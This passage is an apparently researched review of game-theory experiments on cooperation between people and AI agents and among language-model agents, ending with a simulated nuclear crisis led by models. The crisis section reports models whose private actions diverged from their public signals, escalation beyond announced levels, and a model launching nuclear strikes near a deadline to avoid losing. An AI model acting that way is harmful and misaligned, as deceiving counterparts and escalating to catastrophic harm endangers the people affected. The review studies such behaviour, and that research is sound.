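|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 40 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Always cooperate | 6 | 14 | 40 | 15 |
| Tit-for-tat | 9 | 8 | 0 | 40 |
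| Grim trigger | 40 | 56 | 12 | 28 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 5 | 12 | 21 | 8 |
| Two-round punishment | 0 | 8 | 21 | 5 |

These figures come from the version of the paper dated 22 October 2026. In an earlier version, Anwar and Georgalos had 126 participants, who all chatted with the AI, and used Dvorak and Fehrler's data for the human comparison. The later version includes its own human partners and gives a different account of the strategies.

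Anwar and Georgalos conclude that people reciprocate with a human partner but cooperate unconditionally with an AI. When participants could chat before every round, tit-for-tat was the most common strategy against a person but was absent against the AI, where unconditional cooperation was the most common. Without chat, most participants either always defected or used grim trigger. Permanent defection almost vanished once people could talk to the AI.

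The estimates support only part of that conclusion. The difference in tit-for-tat is clear (p = 0.001), but the difference in unconditional cooperation could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.062). The four rules that respond to the partner's behavior account for an estimated 54% of participants against the AI, compared with 80% against a person, so more than half were still cooperating conditionally with the AI.

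A more basic problem is that the strategies are hard to tell apart when cooperation is high, as the earlier table showed. Suppose both sides cooperate in all five rounds of a match, and γ is 0.1, as estimated for the treatment with chat every round. The probability of the participant's moves is then 0.9^5, or 0.59, under every strategy in the table except permanent defection. Only rounds after a defection can distinguish the other five strategies. These rounds made up 46.5% of the total without chat, 28.5% with a human partner, and about 16% in the two treatments with AI chat.

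Even those rounds are a poor test of reciprocity, because they usually followed a defection by the participant. With chat before every round, cooperation broke down in 32% of the matches with the AI, and the human defected first in 95% of those. The AI's moves fitted tit-for-tat better than any other rule in every treatment, and without chat it almost always punished a defection, for 2.4 rounds on average.

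A participant might defect only in round 2 of a five-round match, and the AI might retaliate in round 3. Unconditional cooperation accounts for four of the participant's five moves. Tit-for-tat accounts for only three, because it also calls for a defection in round 4, in reply to the AI's. With γ at 0.1, these moves are nine times as likely under unconditional cooperation as under tit-for-tat, even though the participant tried to exploit the AI, accepted the punishment and gave up.

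This could partly explain why unconditional cooperation seems so common against the AI. Because GPT-5.2 so rarely defected first, it is also unclear how the same people would have treated an AI that did.

### Promises and threats

When the chat took place before a match, 98% of the chatbot's contributions contained a recognisable rule for the repeated game, and about 95% contained a threat to punish defection. The corresponding figures for participants were 21% and 11%. When people could chat before every round, only 1.6% of their contributions contained a threat.

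Anwar and Georgalos report that participants who promised to cooperate as long as their partner cooperated kept that promise in 94% to 98% of the relevant cases, but those who threatened to punish a defection did so in only 50%.

However, these figures combine statements by the participants and the chatbot, and nearly all of the statements were the chatbot's. The 50% figure is based on 108 threats made just after the partner defected. Participants in that treatment made only about 14 threats in total, so at least 94 of the 108 must have come from GPT-5.2. The unfulfilled threats are therefore mainly evidence about the chatbot.

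The figures for promises are also too small to show whether people take a promise to a machine as seriously as a promise to a person. When chat was available before every round, participants stated a checkable rule only 26 times, and followed it 22 times. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues cite earlier research in which people broke promises to a computer more readily than promises to a person. In Crandall's experiment, many people broke some of their promises without knowing whether their partner was a machine.

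People talked to the AI differently. When they could chat before every round, they asked about their partner's strategy in 30% of their chat contributions with the AI, compared with 17% with a person. They discussed payoffs in 14% versus 6%, and whether they could rely on each other in 12% versus 2%. Social or friendly remarks were also more common with the AI. Chat between people was brief, with a median length of two words. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that participants may have been responding to the chatbot's long, strategic messages, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that people think harder when they face a machine.

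### One AI in a group of people

When a person plays a single partner, any defection is aimed at that partner, but in a group people may not be able to treat the AI differently even if they want to. Mutzner and colleagues studied this with a public goods game in which three people and a program played for ten rounds. They told some groups that the fourth player was human and others that it was an AI.

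The program followed one of three rules, which the researchers did not reveal. An unconditional cooperator contributed all 100 of its tokens in every round, and a free rider contributed nothing. A conditional cooperator matched the group's average contribution from the previous round. The researchers multiplied the common pot by 1.5 and divided it equally, so each contributed token returned 0.375 tokens to its giver. After each round, participants saw the group's total and their own earnings, but not what anyone else had given.

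The final sample contained 236 people. Under either label, they contributed about 40 to 50 tokens at the start and 30 to 40 by the end. The estimated difference between the labels was 0.4 tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from about 3 tokens in one direction to 4 in the other. Mutzner and colleagues had predicted lower contributions with an AI. Instead, they could reject any effect of 5 tokens or more, which is stronger evidence that contributions were similar than merely failing to find a difference. They did not preregister the 5-token limit, but a slightly stricter one would have given the same result.

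Participants contributed 0.14 tokens more for each extra token the others had contributed in the previous round, and 0.28 more for each extra token they themselves had contributed. Mutzner and colleagues call the similar behavior under both labels "bounded normative equivalence", meaning that people followed the same norms of cooperation within the limits of this setting. Behavior also didn't differ between the labels in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma after the group game.

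Participants contributed similar amounts under all three of the program's strategies, even though they could see the group's total contribution. If three people contribute 40 tokens each, that total is 220 with an unconditional cooperator and 120 with a free rider. Participants may therefore have reciprocated only weakly with anyone, in which case the label could have had little effect.

The result is also limited because the totals were anonymous. Participants who saw a low total could not tell whether the AI or another person was responsible, and any retaliation would have affected the whole group. Mutzner and colleagues accept that people might treat the AI differently if they could see its contributions. The human majority in the group may also have mattered. *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners* (Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025), which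 used a public goods game with almost 2,000 participants, did find a penalty when people assumed their partners were machines. Only a combination of rewards and punishments eliminated it.

Forty-four participants (18.6% of the sample) said they had at some point doubted what the researchers told them about the group's composition. The label still had no significant effect when these participants were excluded, though the estimate became less precise.

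### What reconciles the results?

Repetition alone does not remove the machine penalty, since it lasted for 50 rounds in Ishowo-Oloko's experiment, but repetition may reduce it. Anwar and Georgalos describe the penalty as clearest in one-shot games without communication. In those games, people's only reasons to cooperate are goodwill or a sense of obligation. Repetition adds a selfish reason, which applies equally whether their partner is a machine or a person.

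A cooperative opening is not enough to ensure reciprocation either. When chat was unavailable, GPT-5.2 almost always opened with cooperation, but participants still defected in about half of the rounds. Participants seemed to learn from experience, although the AI started each match with no memory of the previous one. The share of rounds in which both sides cooperated rose from 34% in the first three matches to 52% in the last three.

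Communication had a much larger effect, but it also helps people cooperate with one another, so it could close a gap between human and AI partners only if it helped more when the partner is an AI. The evidence so far does not show this. Messages doubled mutual cooperation in both of Crandall's pairings. One chat raised cooperation by 35 points with GPT-5.2 and by 53 points between Dvorak and Fehrler's human participants, although the difference in noise makes this comparison rough.

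Experiments with different AI personas suggest that the partner's strategy also matters. In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024), 1,152 people played social dilemma games with communication. The researchers gave their LLM agents selfish, cooperative or fair personas, and only the fair agents won as much cooperation as human partners did. Since the games included communication with all three, communication alone cannot have been enough to win that cooperation. The fair agents, like the human participants, sometimes broke agreements to cooperate that they had made before the game, which suggests that an AI partner does not have to be perfectly reliable. People's response to the cooperative agents resembles how they treated unconditionally kind partners in the older experiments.

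The information people get from a conversation may therefore matter more than the conversation itself. In nearly every message it wrote before a match, GPT-5.2 both promised to cooperate and threatened to punish defection, which gave participants a reason to expect cooperation and a reason not to exploit it. A clear announcement could easily convince someone that the chance of meeting a conditional cooperator was above the 27% threshold. This explanation doesn't require people to feel guilt or affection toward the AI. It also fits the earlier finding in *Response to Partial Tit-for-Tat Strategies* that people cooperated more with a computer after receiving a hint about its strategy.

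Announced retaliation can't be the only reason communication increases cooperation. Anwar and Georgalos cite a study by Niszczota and colleagues in which communication increased cooperation with language models in one-shot games, where a threat to defect in the next round has no force. Perhaps people also feel bound by an agreement or want to be consistent. Anwar and Georgalos did not vary what their chatbot said, so they can't separate the effect of its threats from that of its promises or of the participants' own commitments.

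People's ideas about AI may also have changed. Participants in the 2019 experiment knew only that they were playing a bot, while the students in 2026 were told to expect a kind of chatbot that many had probably used. But familiarity has not removed the penalty everywhere. *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026) reports on research in which an AI could make decisions on a person's behalf. People showed less trust, fairness and cooperation when they knew that the AI was deciding, but behaved normally when they were unsure whether it was.

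A direct test would compare human and AI partners, with and without chat, in the same laboratory. Anwar and Georgalos covered three of these four combinations. They did not test two people playing without chat, so they could not determine whether talking to an AI removes the machine penalty.

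## Do AI agents reciprocate with one another?

Most of the LLM agents tested recently return cooperation when they play the same partner repeatedly, and stop when the partner defects. They do much worse when partners change every round and each agent has to judge a stranger by its record. A few models hardly cooperate with anyone, and successive models from the same developer can behave quite differently.

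Much of the evidence comes from models facing programmed partners, which does not show what two models would do together.

### Tournaments with fixed strategies

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered language models in seven tournaments based on Axelrod's, with his payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0). A standard tournament began with 24 players, made up of ten programmed strategies and two models, with two copies of each. In each of five phases, every player played every other, and then the number of copies of each strategy changed with the square of its relative score, so a strategy that scored 20% above average grew by about 44%.

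The older models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the newer ones were GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The final tournament also included Claude 3 Haiku. Each model's prompt included the chance that the match would end after each round (10%, 25% or 75%) and an instruction to maximise the model's total score.

The models made almost 32,000 decisions and wrote a reason for each. The Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors. OpenAI's models cooperated far more and did badly among hostile opponents as a result. In one tournament, Gemini drove out all but one of its rivals, including the OpenAI agent. Claude was the most likely to restore cooperation, both after being exploited and after exploiting its opponent, and it outperformed OpenAI's model when they met.

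The formulas in the first section show that, with these payoffs, cooperation requires a continuation probability of at least 0.5 with a grim trigger partner and 0.67 with a tit-for-tat partner. A 10% or 25% chance of ending gives a continuation probability of 0.9 or 0.75, which is above both thresholds, while a 75% chance gives 0.25, which is below both. A self-interested player should therefore cooperate with a reciprocator in the longer matches and defect in the shortest ones. Payne and Alloui-Cros report that the models, especially Gemini, took the expected length of the match into account.

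They also argue that the models worked out whom they were facing, but in one of their own examples, a Gemini model mistook retaliation for hostility. It defected in the fourth round against generous tit-for-tat, explaining that the opponent had defected twice and would probably do so again. Generous tit-for-tat never defects first, so its two defections must have been replies to Gemini's defections in the first two rounds.

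Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once. Early luck can determine which strategies survive, so the final populations are weaker evidence than the thousands of individual moves.

Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) found similar results with a larger field of opponents in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*. They matched language models with 240 programmed strategies, in games that either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5% chance of ending after each round. The models did about as well as the best programmed strategies and, like them, were nice (they opened with cooperation), provocable (they answered defection with defection) and generous (they sometimes forgave).

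This study deserves less weight than its size suggests. Its main text never names the models. The introduction describes them as slower than people to adapt when an opponent changes strategy, but in the results they recovered in 3.7 rounds and people in 5.4. The conclusion describes people's cooperation as more lasting, but in the reported figures the models cooperated slightly more, 67% against 62%. Only ten people took part, so neither comparison is strong evidence.

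Singh and colleagues also count the models' wins as a strength. But tit-for-tat never outscores its partner, so if a win means finishing ahead, models that win often must be taking more than simple reciprocity would give them.

### Twenty-five models compared

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Ten of the games measured cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. The models behaved similarly in coordination and competition, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

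The two extremes come from different experiments. In one, sixteen mostly cheaper models played one another, themselves and fixed strategies, with five trials of each combination. In the other, nine models that were more expensive played only the fixed strategies, once each. The table shows a selection of the results, with percentages from the cooperation games.

| Model | Opponents | Cooperation overall | After the opponent cooperated | After the opponent defected |
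|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Fixed strategies | 71.5 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Fixed strategies | 56.2 | 77.5 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | Fixed strategies | 53.7 | 72.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Fixed strategies | 48.4 | 64.8 | 4.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Fixed strategies | 35.7 | 62.8 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.3 | Fixed strategies | 23.0 | 34.0 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Models and fixed strategies | 56.8 | 83.6 | 0.3 |
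| GPT-4o mini | Models and fixed strategies | 50.3 | 67.2 | 18.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Models and fixed strategies | 39.8 | 68.5 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Models and fixed strategies | 28.5 | 54.0 | 11.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Models and fixed strategies | 19.9 | 14.3 | 22.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | Models and fixed strategies | 6.3 | 10.5 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5 nano | Models and fixed strategies | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

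The last two columns are better evidence of reciprocity than the overall rate, which depends on which opponents a model meets. Claude Opus 4.6's opponents cooperated in 72% of rounds, and Claude Haiku 4.5's in 50%. If Opus had met Haiku's mix of opponents and responded to their moves as it did to its own opponents' moves, it would have cooperated in about 49% of rounds after the first instead of 68%. The gap between the two models would have shrunk from about 32 percentage points to 12. This correction is rough because a model's moves influence its opponents' behavior.

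No such adjustment helps with GPT-5 nano, which cooperated only 2% of the time after an opponent had cooperated. A partner using tit-for-tat would have almost no cooperation to reciprocate.

Affonso calls the Gemini 3 models "grudge-holders" because they almost never cooperate right after a defection. Tit-for-tat also responds this way, so distinguishing it from grim trigger requires looking at what a model does once the opponent cooperates again.

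The changes between generations are as striking as the differences between developers. Among OpenAI's smaller models, cooperation fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o mini to 38.5% with GPT-4.1 mini and 6.3% with GPT-5 mini. Affonso warns that a company making this upgrade would get a model that defects 33 times as often, but that figure is the ratio of GPT-4o mini's cooperation rate to GPT-5 nano's. The mini models' defection rate nearly doubled, from about 50% to 94%.

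OpenAI's larger models fell from 53.7% with GPT-4.1 to 23.0% with GPT-5.3, then rose to 48.4% with GPT-5.4. Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% with Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% with Gemini 3. Affonso's figures also include a drop from 56.2% with Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, although he presents Google's trend as a steady rise.

### What the last round reveals

Affonso's models were told that most of the games would last exactly ten rounds. A player who cooperates only for future gains should then defect in round ten, which allows the same last-round test as in the research on people who move second.

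Some models cooperated much less in the tenth and last round than in the ninth. Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate fell from 54% to zero, GPT-4.1's from 47% to 1.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 61% to 32%. The newer Claude Opus 4.6 stayed at 57% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 59%. Affonso cites studies in which people cooperate in 10% to 20% of last rounds.

He concludes that Gemini 3 cooperates as a means to future gains, while the newer Claude models treat cooperation as valuable in itself. The claim about Gemini 3 is well supported, because its cooperation drops suddenly to zero in the last round, which is hard to explain unless the model takes into account that no rounds remain.

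The evidence for the second half is weaker. Affonso accepts that the Claude models may not apply backward induction to these choices. A model that copies its opponent's last move would also cooperate in round ten whenever the opponent cooperated in round nine, even if it did not value cooperation. The test can detect cooperation for future gain, but it cannot show whether players that keep cooperating do so from habit, imitation or goodwill.

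### Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed future interactions between the models, then tested four ways of making cooperation worthwhile again. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They matched the models in every combination and told each to maximise its own points.

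The four games were a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a traveler's dilemma and a trust game. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, each player earns that number. If they differ, the player who named the lower number earns that number plus 2, and the other earns the lower number minus 2. Each player therefore wants to undercut the other, and both end up naming 2. In the trust game, one player decides whether to entrust money to the other, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

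The recent models nearly always defected when they played a game only once, whether or not they used reasoning. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time, and it usually contributed nothing to the public good. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also defected, although it had cooperated in about a third of the last rounds in Affonso's study. This counts somewhat against the idea that it values cooperation for its own sake, but the instruction to maximise points may explain the difference.

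The first remedy was repetition with the same partner, with a continuation probability of 0.8. Agents could see the last three rounds.

The second was reputation, in which each agent met a new partner every round and saw that partner's recent moves. In another version, it also saw the records of the partner's earlier partners. In theory these extra records help, because without them an agent cannot tell a partner that defected to punish a cheat from one that is a cheat itself.

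For mediation, each agent proposed a plan for a neutral program that would choose moves for any player who delegated to it, and the agents voted on which plan to use. A good mediator in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. In this game, each player earned 2 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 3 and the other player 0. When one player delegates to a good mediator, the other therefore earns 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by refusing. A player who delegates alone earns the same as by defecting.

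Contracts worked through enforceable payments, which the agents again proposed and voted on. Suppose a player who cooperates collects 2 points from the other player. If both cooperate, the payments cancel out and each keeps 2. A player who defects against a cooperator earns 3 but pays 2, leaving 1. Cooperating is then the better move whatever the other player does.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all these methods can sustain cooperation among self-interested players. Repetition and reputation do so only if the continuation probability is high enough, and the strongest version of the result holds for reputation only with the longer record. Everyone defecting also remains stable, as in the ordinary repeated game.

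The next table shows average payoffs on a scale from 0 (everyone defected) to 100 (everyone cooperated fully). The last column shows the results when Tewolde and colleagues simulated users switching to the models that earned the most.

| Method | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust | All four | After switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
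| Repetition | 77 | 33 | 36 | 89 | 59 | 99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 41 | 17 | 4 | 67 | 32 | n/a |
| Reputation, longer record | 36 | 10 | 2 | 43 | 23 | n/a |
| Mediation | 83 | 47 | 67 | 81 | 70 | 100 |
| Contracts | 84 | 88 | 71 | 78 | 80 | 100 |

Contracts and mediation restored the most cooperation, but neither relies on reciprocity. A contract changes the payoffs, and a mediator makes cooperation conditional on everyone taking part. Mediation scored lower mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the mediator.

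Repetition is the direct test of reciprocity. It did well in the prisoner's dilemma but much worse in the public goods game, where retaliation is hard to target. The high score of 89 in the trust game measures trust, because at those payoffs the two players' total depends only on whether the first player entrusts the money. It does not directly measure whether the second player shared.

Reputation was the weakest remedy. In the reputation games, the models punished defection, defecting in 80% to 100% of rounds against partners who had just defected. But they did not reward cooperation, and they cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record. The models never cited reciprocity in their written reasons, and they mentioned uncertainty about the other player in 58% of them.

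Results were worse with the longer record, perhaps because the models handle long histories badly. When only the partner's record was visible, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 54% to 41% to 32% as the continuation probability rose from 0.7 to 0.8 to 0.9. This is puzzling because a player who cares about the future should cooperate more as that probability rises. Cooperation showed no clear trend under repetition, which is less surprising because all three probabilities are well above the 0.5 threshold for cooperation with these payoffs.

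The near-perfect scores in the last column come from a change in the mix of models, as those that earned less lost users, and not from any model learning to cooperate. With repetition, mediation or contracts in place, the models that earned most were ones that cooperated with each other. Without any of these mechanisms, the same process favored defectors.

High total payoffs also don't show which agents gained. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point each player gets when nobody contributes. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 each gets when everyone cooperates fully. Both figures varied a lot between runs, but they suggest an agent can sign a bad contract and lose by cooperating.

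### What messages change

Tewolde and colleagues left out ordinary conversation because words alone do not change the payoffs, so defection remains the better move in a single round. In repeated games, messages may still help agents settle on a pattern of play. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) tested this with four small models that anyone can download: Qwen 2.5 7B, Falcon 3 7B, Granite 3.3 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

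Lorè and colleagues had two copies of a model play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma or one of three other games, including one called Harmony, in which cooperating always gives a player the higher payoff. They did this without telling the models how many rounds there would be. In half of the matches, each copy sent the other a one-sentence, non-binding message before every move. The researchers presented each game in six ways, for instance as a business matter or an international dispute, and ran 19,200 pairs in all.

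Without messages, agents changed their move from one round to the next 63.8% of the time, above the 50% expected from tossing a coin. With messages, the rate fell to 18.9%. In the prisoner's dilemma alone, it fell by 45.8 percentage points.

The rate was so high without messages because most Qwen and Granite agents changed their move every round. Many pairs alternated between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, even in Harmony. These models were not reciprocating, because two tit-for-tat players that open with the same move keep making it.

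Messages made play more cooperative as well as steadier. Depending on the game, they raised the share of cooperative moves by 18 to 23 percentage points and the share of rounds with mutual cooperation by 26 to 30. Steadier play alone would not have shown more cooperation, since an agent that always defects never changes its move. But the improvement may owe little to reciprocity, because an agent that cooperates whatever its partner does would also play steadily.

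Messages also affected some models much more than others, cutting switching by 83 points in Qwen and 74 in Granite, but by only 15 in Gemma and 8 in Falcon. Of the 96 combinations of model, game and presentation, 71 became significantly steadier and five became less steady.

The content of the messages seems to matter. When Lorè and colleagues removed a part of Qwen's and Falcon's internal activity that distinguished cooperative messages from selfish ones, the agents switched more often. A message's effect also depended on what the partner had just done.

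### Wording, recall and replacement

All of these results depend on the prompts, which differ across studies. Payne and Alloui-Cros told their models to maximise their score, as did Tewolde and colleagues. An agent that defects after such an instruction may only be obeying it, so the level of cooperation in these studies is weak evidence of what the same model would do for a user who asked it to be fair.

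Researchers have controlled for some of the simpler effects of wording. Affonso randomised the names and order of the moves, but did not run his planned variations in the story, the stated goal and the model's personality at scale. Singh and colleagues tried several prompts in a pilot study and kept the one that gave the most consistent results, which hides how much the results depend on wording. The five reversals in Lorè's experiment, most of them in games presented as social or team situations, show that changing the story can reverse an effect. Affonso also cites work in which cooperation varied with the stakes and the language.

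A second reason for doubt is that the models were trained on many texts that discuss the prisoner's dilemma, Axelrod's payoffs and the success of tit-for-tat. Singh and colleagues even named the game in their prompt. A model could therefore repeat a well-known strategy without being able to reciprocate in an unfamiliar conflict.

Payne and Alloui-Cros argue against this explanation because their matches had uncertain endings, random opponents and encounters between models that no earlier text described, so the models could not simply recall the winning move. But a model could still apply a memorised general rule to new situations, such as copying the other player or defecting when the game is about to end. Their better evidence is that models trained on much of the same literature played so differently.

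Tewolde and colleagues kept the games' names out of their prompts. They still suspect that their models did best in the prisoner's dilemma because it is either simple or common in training text, though their results do not settle which. Repetition worked less well in the more obscure traveler's dilemma, but it also worked poorly in the famous public goods game. The first player usually trusted the second in a form of the trust game that, as far as the researchers know, nobody had tried with AI agents before. Recalling a game from training text may make cooperation easier, but how well known a game is does not by itself explain where cooperation succeeds.

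An agent that has memorised tit-for-tat still rewards cooperation and punishes defection, so the source of the rule makes no difference to a partner in the same game. But the agent may fail to apply the rule in negotiations and crises that do not look like a textbook game.

Rapid model turnover is the most damaging of the three problems. Payne and Alloui-Cros described OpenAI's models as cooperative and Google's as ruthless. Affonso tested the newer pair of those models and found the same difference, with GPT-4o mini cooperating in 50.3% of rounds and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 28.5%. In the next generation the order reversed, and GPT-5 mini cooperated in 6.3% of rounds while Gemini 3 Flash cooperated in 56.8%. The "fingerprints" that Payne and Alloui-Cros found were specific to particular releases, not to the companies.

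The other studies also used older models. Lorè and colleagues tested Qwen 2.5, although the work of Tewolde and colleagues and of Affonso already includes Qwen3 and Qwen 3.5 models. By October 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had also introduced newer flagship models than any in these experiments, so the reported cooperation rates may not hold for them.

Of the 25 models Affonso tested, 24 cooperated more often after their opponent had cooperated than after it had defected. Llama 3.3 70B did the reverse. The size of the difference was less consistent than its direction. It was one percentage point for GPT-5 nano and 88 points for Claude Opus 4.6.

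## Do threats and punishment produce cooperation when an AI is involved?

In simulated crises between AI agents, opponents usually responded to threats by standing firm or escalating. Penalties have worked better in games where the players could agree on terms first, or where everyone understood what counted as cooperating. Part of the difference is that the crisis games left out some of the conditions that make threats work.

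### What a threat needs

Deterrence works only if the target understands which act will be punished, believes the other side will carry out the punishment, and would rather give up the act than be punished. The target must also expect to be spared if it complies, since otherwise it has no reason to hold back.

A simple inequality brings belief, preference and the expectation of being spared together. Let g be what the target gains from the act and c the cost of the punishment. Let p be the chance of punishment if the target goes ahead, and q the chance of punishment if it does not. The threat deters when

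g < (p − q) × c.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma used earlier, a single defection gained 7 points and a two-round punishment took away an average of 43. The threat deters defection if defecting raises the chance of punishment by more than 7/43, or about 16 percentage points. A 20% chance of punishment is therefore enough if a player who cooperates is never punished, but even certain punishment fails if that player would be punished 90% of the time anyway.

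The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence from compellence, which means using a threat to make the other side do something, such as withdraw. A deterrent threat has succeeded if the target stays where it is, so a researcher who counts only retreats will miss successful deterrence.

### A simulated nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash) lead rival nuclear powers in crises. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

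On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action. In the signal, the model announced its move and said what it would do if the opponent crossed some line, but its action could differ from the move it announced. Both sides moved at the same time, and neither saw the other's signal until the next turn. Each model could then compare the opponent's announcements and actions over the last five turns, and it could see the worst deceptions for longer.

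The models chose each action from a ladder of 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each option a number between −95 and 1,000 but showed the models only descriptions in words. The side that chose the higher option gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices, and a lead of five points won the game.

Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions that had an observable next turn. The rate was lower after actual nuclear strikes, though Payne reports it as 18% in the main text and 14% (4 of 28) in an appendix. Verbal threats worked about as well as nuclear-level actions. Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 27% of the models' 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that".

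Eight of the 30 options were concessions, some only symbolic, and no model chose any of them. The mildest option any model chose was a return to pre-crisis positions, which accounted for 6.9% of all choices.

These percentages are weaker evidence against deterrence than they look. Payne does not report how often opponents de-escalated without being threatened, so it is impossible to tell whether the threats helped, did harm or made no difference. The other 73% of conditional threats also include cases in which the opponent stayed at the same level, and some of those were successes if the threat was meant to prevent escalation.

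### Reputation

The table shows the three models' results. Wins exclude games against a copy of the same model. A signal counts as matching the action if the two are within 50 points on Payne's scale.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Average action, without and with a deadline | 187, 198 | 78, 200 | 183, 180 |
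| Actions that matched the signal | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| Opponents' "highly credible" ratings for resolve, without and with a deadline | 46%, 47% | 43%, 67% | 31%, 23% |
| Opponent de-escalated after a nuclear strike by this model | 1 of 12 | 2 of 7 | 1 of 9 |

Payne argues that credibility came from action, since the few threats that worked came from models that had already shown they would follow through. Having a large arsenal or talking about it achieved little. GPT-5.2 made 241 conditional threats, seven times as many as Claude, and regularly failed to carry them out. In one game it warned that it would respond with "appropriate measures" if its opponent used nuclear weapons. Claude used them that same turn, while GPT-5.2 was still only signalling. Claude took this as proof that the threats were empty and pressed on.

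GPT-5.2's credibility therefore did not help it. Without a deadline it usually held back, so its opponents trusted it to do so and learned that they could safely escalate. In terms of the inequality, its record had lowered p, the chance that an aggressor would suffer for attacking. It lost all four open-ended games against other models, even though Payne reports that it had the larger share of nuclear power in them.

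The figures for immediate responses support the credibility argument less strongly. Opponents de-escalated after 29% of Claude's conditional threats and 27% of GPT-5.2's, although Claude was much more likely to follow through. GPT-5.2 had the weakest reputation for using force but the best record after a nuclear strike. Payne suggests that its strikes came as a shock, but with two successes in seven, chance is as good an explanation. The case for credibility through action rests mainly on who won and on what the models wrote about one another.

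The scoring also favored action over threats. A threat to destroy the opponent's cities counted in full toward territory only if either side had already used a nuclear weapon in that game. Until then, the game scored it as a much milder threat. Payne included this rule to preserve the line between threatening and using nuclear weapons.

Claude's signalling could have weakened deterrence in a different way. At low levels, its actions matched its signals 84% of the time. Once it reached nuclear levels, it usually went further than it had announced, doing so in 70% of its middle-level actions and 60% of its high-level ones. Payne treats this as shrewd, and it was associated with winning. But an opponent that expects to be hit harder than announced has less reason to think compliance will spare it, which raises q and makes the threat less effective.

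In the games between copies of the same model, what a player had a reputation for mattered more than how credible it was. Two copies of Claude, each highly credible to the other, reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and finished the game in seven. Payne concludes that high mutual credibility can speed up a conflict. But two copies of GPT-5.2 also rated each other highly credible, and they played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling.

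### Deadlines

Nine games had no deadline beyond the general limit of 40 turns. In the other twelve, the models were told that the game would end after 12, 15 or 20 turns and that whoever held more territory then would win.

GPT-5.2 changed the most when games had a deadline. It used nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all eight with one, six of which it won. In a contest over mineral deposits, it was behind on the fifteenth and last turn. It reasoned that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was certain defeat, so it launched a nuclear strike and won. In another game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won outright.

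A deadline weakens threats because no one can punish a move made on the last turn. This is also why some models defect in the last round of a repeated game. A player that is about to lose has little to fear from retaliation anyway, so the deadline also makes a last gamble more attractive.

GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times by accident. Payne had given each nuclear-level action a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally moving one to three steps up the ladder. These accidents turned a final warning and a campaign of limited strikes into full-scale attacks. Only Gemini chose all-out war, on the fourth turn of a game.

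The accidents made deterrence harder too. Only the side that had the accident knew it was one, so an opponent might punish a model for an escalation it had never ordered. Some models tried to benefit from this by letting the opponent think they were reckless.

Payne acknowledges that the crises with deadlines used different scenarios from the open-ended ones, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario. The open-ended crises concerned alliances and shifts in power. Those with deadlines included a threatened first strike and an attempt to overthrow the government, where a leader might escalate sooner even without a deadline.

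### What the crisis games rewarded

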